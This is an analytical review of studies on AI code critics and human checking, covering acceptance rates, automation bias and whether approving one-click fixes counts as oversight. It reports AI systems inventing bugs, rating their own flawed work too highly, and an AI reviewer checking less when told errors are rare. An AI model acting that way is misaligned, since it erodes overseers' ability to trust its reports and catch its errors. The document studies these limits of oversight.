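In October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, 52.7 per cent of its comments led the author to change the code, often with help from Codex. The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on pull requests written by people.

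The figures show that developers found many of the comments worth acting on, but they don't show how carefully anyone checked them. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, of which 80 are right. A team that checks every comment perfectly will make 80 changes. A team that presses Fix every time will make 100 changes, including 20 for problems that don't exist, and will have a higher acceptance rate. A low rate is also ambiguous, because developers may have checked the comments and found them wrong, or never read them.

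The same uncertainty affects the comparison between code from Codex and code from people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on people's. But the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and in a separate test the reviewer caught a smaller share of the known bugs in that code than in code from people. Models often rate their own flawed work too highly, which could explain the difference, though the two sets of bugs may also have differed in difficulty.

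Cursor reports a similar measure for Bugbot. In *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*, Kaplan (2026) reports that the share of identified bugs that users resolved before merging rose from 52 to 76 per cent over six months, while the number of bugs identified per review nearly doubled. Kaplan concludes that Bugbot was raising fewer false alarms. This is plausible, but the share could also have risen because repairs became easier or users accepted them less carefully. Developers merged just over 35 per cent of Autofix's changes, so they were not accepting everything, but the changes they left out may include good repairs that nobody read.

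*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,335 pull requests from three software projects at Beko, a maker of home appliances. Of these, 1,568 were made after the company introduced a reviewer that used GPT-4. Company policy required developers to label each of its comments before merging. Developers marked 73.8 per cent of 1,408 labelled comments as resolved, meaning that they had made the suggested change, and 21.3 per cent as faulty or impossible to carry out.

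The labels may overstate how often developers changed the code. About 1,040 comments were labelled "resolved", but Cihan and colleagues counted only 88 sets of changes between the automated comments and the first human ones, and 69 after the human ones. One set of changes can address several comments, so the numbers are compatible, but the researchers also suspect that some developers chose "resolved" when another label would have been correct. When a label or a click is compulsory, people may complete it just to get on with their work.

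With the reviewer, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, possibly because developers had more comments to deal with. One developer complained that every fix triggered another review, and that the later reviews were often redundant. The reviewer may not have caused all of the delay, because the study compared different periods without a control group, and much of the data came from the summer, when many staff were on holiday.

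Closing times did fall in one of the three projects, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes, and comments by human reviewers there fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request. The automated reviewer may have dealt with the problems that people used to point out, or people may have stopped looking for them. In a survey at the company, one developer worried that colleagues would ignore other problems, assuming the bot would have reported them.

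## Whether people check more carefully

An experiment can test the Beko developer's worry that colleagues would leave problems to the bot. First, though, someone has to decide what counts as careful checking, and researchers have measured at least four different things. A more careful person might

1. spend more time checking,
2. inspect more of the output,
3. find more of the errors that the critic missed, or
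4. accept fewer wrong findings and wrong fixes.

One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a lamp summary makes four false claims, and the critic reports two of them along with a false alarm about the colour of the base. One reader spends ten minutes on the critic's report, looks at nothing else and accepts all three findings. Another does a better check in three minutes by comparing every sentence with the specification sheet, spotting the other two false claims and dismissing the false alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual terms for the first reader's two mistakes. Missing a problem that an automated aid did not flag is an error of omission, and following its wrong advice is an error of commission.

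The total number of errors found is a poor measure of care, because it includes the ones the critic found. Suppose the critic reports a share r of the real errors and the person keeps all of those reports. If s is the share of the remaining errors that the person finds, the total share found is

r + (1 − r)·s

If the critic finds 80 per cent of the errors (r = 0.80) and the person finds 10 per cent of those it missed (s = 0.10), together they find 82 per cent. Someone who works alone and finds half the errors has a lower total but has searched much more effectively. A critic can therefore improve the result even if the person checks less, and only s measures what the person's own search added.

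Few researchers measure whether people check what an AI tells them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as shopping or medical diagnosis. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI's answers, but only six examined whether they verified them, and two whether they doubted them. In many of the others, the only evidence that people had become more sceptical or checked more was that they relied less on wrong answers.

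### Robot programmers with a Fix button

Kim and colleagues tested RoboCritics with 18 people aged 19 to 68. Nine had the critics and their Fix buttons, and nine used the same interface without them. Everyone had ten minutes for each of three tasks: throwing objects into a recycling bin, sorting apples by ripeness and preparing breakfast. The score was again out of 10.

| Task | Score with critics | Score without critics | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
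|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 1.7 (−1.1 to 4.4) |

The breakfast task had the largest difference, but individual scores varied so much that chance could explain it. The other two differences are statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.026 and 0.027), though neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running three tests. A gain of 1.2 points is slightly more than the gain from one critic changing its flag from Error to Warning.

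As in the test without users, the critics that guided the revisions also computed the scores. Someone could have gained the extra points by pressing Fix until the warnings stopped, without reading any of them. People with the buttons produced programs with fewer violations of the critics' rules, but the scores don't measure any of the four kinds of care.

Kim and colleagues recorded which critics people switched on, but they did not report how closely anyone read a finding or inspected a revised program. They could have tested this better by planting a fault outside the critics' rules, such as having the generator put an unripe apple in the box for ripe ones, and counting how many people in each group noticed.

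Interviews after the tasks suggest that people used the buttons differently. One participant described "just being kind of lazy", assuming the program would work once fixed and planning to click again if it didn't. Another learned from the fixes which numbers to change to adjust the arm's movement. A third focused on collisions because the critic's description drew attention to them, and a fourth hardly used the critics, seeing them as fine-tuning for after the task was complete. The two groups gave similar ratings for workload and ease of use, but with only nine people in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

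The participant who clicked without looking may have been avoiding effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Correction also takes extra work with a Fix button, because accepting the critic's suggested change takes one click, while asking for a better one means typing an instruction.

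### Code reviewers who start from an automated report

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the search itself. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of them. A third of the reviews started without an existing review. Another third started from one written by GPT-4, through ChatGPT, which the developer could edit, cut or add to. The rest started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatic.

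| | No starting review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review, mean | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from it, mean | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, mean | 42 | 56 | 57 |
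| Minutes spent, median | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT gave them. This is higher than 7.1 out of 8.8 (81 per cent), presumably because they averaged the percentages from each review. They treat a kept issue as one the reviewer considered valid, so the figure does not show how many of the kept issues were wrong.

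The extra issues were mostly minor. Two experienced developers who took no other part in the study rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and other problems that ChatGPT reported averaged 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious faults, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

#### Did the report narrow the search?

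ChatGPT found 42 per cent of the planted problems on average, and reviewers who started from its reviews reported a median of 50 per cent. The formula for total errors found then gives 0.50 = 0.42 + 0.58·s, so s is about 0.14, meaning that reviewers found roughly one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed. If they had found half of those problems, as the manual reviewers did with the full set, the total would have been 71 per cent. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing ChatGPT's review first biased the reviewers.

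Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT reported the easy problems and left the hard ones, which people would have missed anyway. In that case s would be low even if the reviewers searched as hard as ever. A fairer comparison would use the manual reviewers' success rate on the problems ChatGPT missed. The calculation also mixes an average with a median, so it is only a rough guide.

Tufano and colleagues found that the odds of spotting a planted problem were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, after adjusting for experience, program and type of problem. But the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double, so the study is too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

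The drop from 484 lines to 371 is in the totals for 24 reviews. The number of lines covered by a single review did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people who started from the same report tended to comment on the same places. In one program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues at places that neither of the others mentioned, compared with three issues when the reviewers started from ChatGPT's report. A second reviewer would therefore catch less of what the first one missed if both began with the same report. The line counts include only the lines people commented on, and reviewers may have read many others.

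The automated reviews saved no time. Both groups that received one took longer on average than the manual reviewers, though the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Part of the time went on reading and writing comments, which took 17 minutes on average with the complete review and 12 minutes with no automated review.

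Developers in ordinary projects accept far fewer automated comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 60 to 70 per cent of comments written by language models stayed unresolved. The difference may be due more to the effort involved than to people's judgement of the comments. In the experiment, a comment stayed unless someone chose to delete it, but in a real project someone who agrees with a comment usually has to change the code.

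#### What the complete review suggests about better critics

ChatGPT's review came from a model that is now old, so the complete review is more useful for thinking about newer critics. It listed every planted problem, and the reviewers who received it believed a program had written it. They kept everything in it, so their final reviews were about as good as it was on those problems. They did not finish sooner, probably because they still had to read each finding and check it against the code. They also had no way to know that they could stop searching, because a complete report looks much like an incomplete one.

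The developers who had the report also did not appear to stop looking for problems themselves. Their final reviews averaged 9.6 issues, of which 4.0 came from the report, so they added about 5.6 of their own. Manual reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted and roughly 5.7 were not. By this count, people with a very good report found about as many other problems as people with no report. This is evidence against the Beko developer's worry, though the comparison is rough and doesn't measure how serious the extra issues were.

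The complete review also listed every planted problem, so it could not show how well people would search for a serious error that a very good critic had overlooked. Testing this would require a report that listed, say, nine problems out of ten. Most participants also saw each kind of report only once, and people who have seen a hundred accurate reports may well treat the next one differently. Tufano and colleagues call for longer studies, in which developers have time to form an opinion of the tool.

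Current critics still miss many errors. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test with 584 pull requests that each contain one known defect, the best automated reviewers caught about a third of the defects. Suppose a critic finds a third of the errors, and a person working alone would find half. With the critic's report, that person must still find a quarter of the errors the critic missed to reach half overall. If they found only one in seven of those, as in the estimate from Tufano and colleagues, the total would be about 43 per cent, less than the person would have found alone.

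People may find it hard to notice that a critic has low recall. *CR-Bench-v2* rates 78.0 per cent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detected only 8.1 per cent of the known defects. Someone who judged the tool by its comments would probably think well of it.

### People who found more flaws with a critic's help

The best evidence that critics help people comes from two studies at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries that answered a question about a text. Evaluators who could see the criticism found about 50 per cent more flaws than those who could not. It helped them find both ordinary mistakes and flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

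In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did something similar for code, training a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's output. In 63 per cent of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, but it sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer invented ones.

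These are real gains for a company that wants fewer faulty programs. The CriticGPT study also gives direct evidence of the fourth kind of care, since people rejected some of the critic's wrong findings. There is less evidence that they searched more. Saunders and colleagues' count includes flaws that evaluators learned about from the model. The teams of people and CriticGPT also didn't catch clearly more bugs than the model alone, as they should have if people had found many that it missed.

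The results are compatible with those of Tufano and colleagues. CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than the people it helped, so the bugs it found raised their total. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted problems, fewer than the developers found without help, and their total stayed the same. In each case the critic's recall could explain most of the result. The people in both OpenAI studies also had the job of finding flaws. Someone who presses Fix usually wants to finish a robot program or a web page, and may have less patience for checking.

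### Source passages and written explanations

What a critic shows people affects how well they can check its verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people recruited online, who judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about conservation. Each person judged 15 answers, such as the location of a study or its main finding, of which 30 per cent on average were wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

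The first three rows of the table come from Irons and colleagues. The last two follow from those figures by a short calculation. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people reject and c the share of right answers that they accept. Since 70 per cent of the answers were right,

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and gives

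w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy of judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy differed little between the three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who saw an explanation caught only about two in five of the wrong answers, while the other two groups caught roughly three quarters or more. The explanation group's overall accuracy was similar because it accepted nearly all the right answers. Irons and colleagues also measured the rejection of wrong answers directly, and the explanation group again did much worse than the other two. All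 three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

Time is a weak measure of care. People who saw the passages were faster than those with the full article, and there is no sign that they caught fewer wrong answers. They did reject more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a complicated answer. For short facts such as a location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation.

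Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were not a fair sample of what a good critic would write, even though it sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In effect, they received reports from a critic that approved too many answers. The result helps predict how people treat a report that wrongly finds no errors, but it does not show that every written explanation makes people careless.

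The third group also could not open the article, so they could only judge whether the explanation sounded right. The researchers excluded responses from people who had rarely opened the help they were given, so the results describe people who made some effort. Professionals with a stake in the data might check more carefully.

Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. However, *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer much easier than solving the problem unaided.

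Structured feedback on the lamp summary could state that the battery life is consistent with the manufacturer's information, or it could show the line of the specification sheet that gives 14 hours. The second version lets a person check the claim in a few seconds.

### Highlighting possible errors

Another way to help people check is to mark the places where an error is most likely. The consulting company Accenture and researchers at MIT tried this with 140 research professionals, according to Fortune (2024). Each participant had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT's output. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole describes the tool's three colours. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. Orange marked claims that might be untrue, and blue listed things from the prompt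 that the output had left out.

One group saw all three colours, another saw two, and a third saw none. Stackpole reports that two colours made people check the text more carefully for inaccuracies and omissions without slowing them much, and gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. The researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, also reports higher accuracy with no significant increase in time.

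Stackpole gives no figures for the size of either effect. The measure was the number of errors and omissions people found, including those the tool had marked, so someone who checked only the orange text would have improved their score. Purple text might even discourage checking, since the colour means that a passage matches a source. A count of the errors found in unmarked text would show whether the colours made people read more carefully or only directed them to the marked errors.

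People who had the highlighting were no more likely to say that it had made them more accurate. Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked on the experiment, takes this as a sign that people may overestimate their ability to detect AI errors. They may also have had no way to know how many errors they would have missed without the highlighting. In either case, asking users is a poor way to find out whether a checking tool helps them.

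A general warning is easier to add than highlighting, but it seems to do less. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its advice on diagnoses. Describing the kinds of cases in which a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three fields. Developers could therefore tell users which checks a critic does not perform, such as whether the robot has picked up the right apple.

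### Before or after the person's own check

A critic's report may narrow a person's search less if they see it after looking for themselves. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But early comments can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some with earlier reviewers' comments already visible. The comments helped those reviewers find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

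In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried both arrangements at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it only responded when the developer asked a question. The researchers chose this second arrangement partly because of the results from Tufano and colleagues.

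Most developers preferred to see the report first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions instead when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control of the review. Several worried about depending too much on an early report. One said the suggested improvements would take up so much attention that "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". Others thought the assistant had pointed out things they would have missed.

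Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not count the defects that anyone found, so the study can't show which arrangement led to better reviews. The researchers also sat with the developers and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made the developers more careful than usual. Still, the preferences point to a practical difficulty, because people most want the report first when they don't know the code, which is also when they are least able to tell what the report has left out.

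One participant suggested a compromise in which the assistant would first explain what the code does, the person would look for problems, and the assistant would then say whether there were any others. This would give people the background they wanted without directing them to particular faults. Neither Tufano and colleagues nor Aðalsteinsson and colleagues tested this approach. It would also be harder to use with a one-click fix, because the button normally appears with the critic's finding, before the person has formed an opinion.

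### What people say and where they look

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other material online, but a survey can't show how often they do this or how well.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, observed checking directly by recording the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels attributed some passages to a language model and showed the prompt it had supposedly received, but people had written all the code. The same passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference came from the label and not from the quality of the code.

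The eye tracker measured how long a person's gaze rested on a passage and how far it jumped between stops. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming. People spent longer on labelled code, and the difference was largest for complex passages. They looked at one 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60 per cent. Jump length hardly changed. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they looked at it for longer.

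Twenty of the 32 participants said they applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 changed their criteria according to the mistakes they expected from a language model, with some concentrating on logic and others on style. Fourteen used the prompt in the label to understand the code or to check whether it did what someone had asked for, which may account for part of the extra time.

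Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them people found. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That correlation is encouraging, but people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed something wrong with it.

The label in this experiment gave people a reason to be suspicious. A report that found no faults might instead reassure them. Researchers could test this by showing people the same code labelled as approved by an automated reviewer, then recording where they looked and which planted faults they found.

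### The experiments compared

In the table, "total" means that the count includes errors the critic or highlighting had already pointed out.

| Study | Help or label | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Critics with Fix buttons | Score computed by the same critics | Significantly higher on two of three tasks |
| Tufano and colleagues | ChatGPT's review | Time, lines commented on, planted problems found | No significant change in time; more overlap between reviewers; median of 50% found with or without it |
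| Tufano and colleagues | Complete review presented as automatic | The same | Nearly all planted problems reported; no time saved |
| Saunders and colleagues | Model-written criticism | Total flaws found | About 50% more |
| McAleese and colleagues | CriticGPT | Total bugs found, invented bugs reported | About as many bugs as the critic alone; fewer invented ones |
| Irons and colleagues | Three source passages | Time, wrong answers rejected | Faster than with the full article; no sign of more missed errors |
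| Irons and colleagues | Model's explanation | The same | Fastest; far fewer wrong answers rejected |
| Stackpole, on Accenture | Highlighting of possible errors | Total errors and omissions found, time | Better scrutiny with two colours; little extra time |
| Aðalsteinsson and colleagues | Report first or on request | Preferences | Most preferred the report first |
| Khojah and colleagues | Label saying that AI wrote the code | Time looking at code, length of eye movements | Up to 60% longer; no change in how closely people read |

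## Whether approving fixes amounts to oversight

A company that requires a person to approve every fix can claim that this person oversees the system. That claim depends on four premises.

1. The person sees the problems that matter.
2. The person can judge whether a fix is right.
3. The person does judge it, at each click.
4. The person can change the outcome by refusing.

### Seeing the problems that matter

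A Fix button appears only next to something the critic has reported. If the critic misses 30 of 100 errors, the person gets 70 buttons and no sign of the other 30. Errors that revision has hidden from the critic don't get a button either. The lack of a warning can also discourage people from looking for errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article on medical AI, reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, much as a critic might report no errors.

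In defense of the Fix button, critics do find problems that people would have missed, and the person is still free to read the whole output. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested automated code reviewers on bugs that developers had found and fixed in real projects. People did worse than the automated reviewers on severe bugs and reliability problems, but better on code that would be hard to maintain. A critic may therefore help a person see important problems they would miss alone. But reading the whole output is a final review, and a Fix button gives people no particular reason to do one.

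### Judging a fix

Judging a fix is usually easier than writing one, because the change may be only two lines long and the critic has explained what was wrong. For the lamp summary, anyone with the specification sheet can confirm that 14 hours is right.

The changed lines of code often don't contain enough information to reveal a bug. In two large company codebases that Yang and colleagues studied, only 22.8 per cent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent in open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files or of what the program does when it runs. The automated reviewers' odds of catching a new bug were also about half as high when the pull request was itself a bug fix. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers checked mainly whether the fix worked and checked less for what else it might break. A person who has just read the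 critic's description of one fault may do the same.

Judgement also depends on knowing the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Her first irony, as restated in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. According to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks. It also quotes Bainbridge's warning that losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In a critic loop, the model writes the code and handles the simple corrections, which leaves the person to decide the hard cases in code they didn't write. Thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, the review *the ironies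 of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Judging at each click

People who can judge a fix may stop doing so after they have reviewed many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

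There is some evidence that automation bias is weaker in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, while all four of the others tested experts on tasks suited to their jobs. The survey concludes that many participants may have had no incentive to check. This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to professional programmers. A lack of incentive does not explain the radiologists' results, since they were experts reading mammograms, although the AI system was simulated.

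The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that mental workload increases the bias. In flight simulations described in *Check the box!*, pilots showed less of it when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. Telling people about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system also helped. A Fix button may make the bias worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists frictionless interfaces among the features that can signal to users that oversight is unnecessary.

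#### Rare errors

A better generator makes bad fixes rarer, and people are worse at spotting rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that other researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers.

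Suppose someone reviews 1,000 fixes, of which 10 are wrong. At the miss rate from the image experiment, they would let three bad fixes through. If 500 were wrong and they missed 7 per cent, they would let 35 through. Fewer bad fixes get through with the better generator, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of the bad ones. Reading code is different from searching an image, so the actual rates could be quite different.

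Researchers offer more than one explanation for the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of cases, and they attribute most misses to lapses of attention. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) study a shift in people's criterion, in which they require stronger evidence before they report a target. Asking people to slow down may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

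#### When it makes sense not to look

Clicking without checking can be a reasonable choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when a check is worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is present, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes someone will lose if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above

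κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. For a fix that anyone can undo in a few minutes, c is small, so the threshold is much higher. A person might then sensibly approve everything, but they would be delegating the decision rather than overseeing it.

The choice also depends on what people believe about the error rate. In Lijo's example, suppose more than 8.5 per cent of drafts are wrong and a reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra defects later take up more time than this saves, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone else often loses that later time, so the reviewer may never learn of the mistake.

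Lijo tested the prediction with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. The experiment included no people, but it shows how being told that errors are rare can make a checker both faster and less accurate.

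### Refusing

Rejecting a fix leaves the original fault in place. If someone refuses a bad correction to the lamp summary, the 40-hour claim remains, and they need another way to correct it or stop the summary from going out. Most of the tools provide one. A programmer can close a draft pull request or edit the code, and a RoboCritics user can decide not to run the program on the arm. Users have less control in Bugbot's existing-branch setting, where refusing a repair means undoing it.

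This is the easiest of the four premises for a designer to satisfy, since the system only has to wait for the person and let them stop the output. But rejecting one fix does not change later ones, so if a critic repeatedly misapplies a rule, the person has to keep rejecting its fixes unless they can also edit the criteria or the critic's instructions.

### Why independence matters

Even if the person judges every fix perfectly and can always refuse, they have only dealt with the errors the critic reported. Suppose the critic misses 30 per cent of all errors and a person working alone misses 50 per cent. If the checks are independent, the person is as likely to miss an error that the critic caught as one that it missed. The share that both miss is then

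0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

so 15 of 100 errors remain. The table shows what happens when the critic's report affects where the person looks.

| Who checks, and how | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 |
| Critic alone | 30 |
| Critic, then a person who looks only where it points | 30 |
| Critic, then a person who finds one in seven of the errors it missed | 26 |
| Critic and person, independently | 15 |

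The one-in-seven figure is the rough estimate from the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Someone who checks only what the critic flags can still prevent bad fixes, but can't catch the 30 errors the critic missed.

Separate checks are not always independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. The public part of the benchmark from Yang and colleagues contains 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. It was built so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which came to light later. The best automated reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, included in its top five findings 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught, but only 64.2 per cent of those they had missed.

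Overall, the automated reviewer missed 28.1 per cent of the bugs. Together, it and the human reviewers missed 17.9 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent expected if their misses had been independent. The human reviewers had worked without its findings, and it did not see their comments. If they had checked only what it flagged, the combined figure would have been 28.1 per cent. The true figures are probably all higher, since the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found.

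Adding people doesn't restore independence if they all start from the same report. In the flight simulations described in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots working alone.

### When there is too much to read

Many organisations don't have time to check every output independently. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests eventually rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table gives the approximate share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

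| Review received | Before the change | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the earlier shares are typical of early 2025, the number of pull requests that people commented on grew by about two-thirds over the period, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the reviewers' additional work consisted of approving without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures do not show how many of these approvals were careless.

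The measured quality of the code did not fall. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so results may differ at other companies.

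OpenAI has gone further with one internal product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team that began with three engineers had Codex write all of the product's code, about a million lines in five months. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the changes until all the reviewers approve. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work. The engineers set priorities, turn users' comments into acceptance criteria and check the results. When an agent struggles, they look for a missing tool, rule or document and have Codex add it.

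The team merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Tufano and colleagues' unaided reviewers took an average of 42 minutes to review a small program, so reviewing 3.5 pull requests at that speed would take about two and a half hours a day. It would probably take longer, because the team's million lines of code were spread over about 1,500 pull requests, an average of more than 600 lines each. Full review would therefore have taken up much of the engineers' time, though it was perhaps not impossible. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce work much faster than people can review it, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work.

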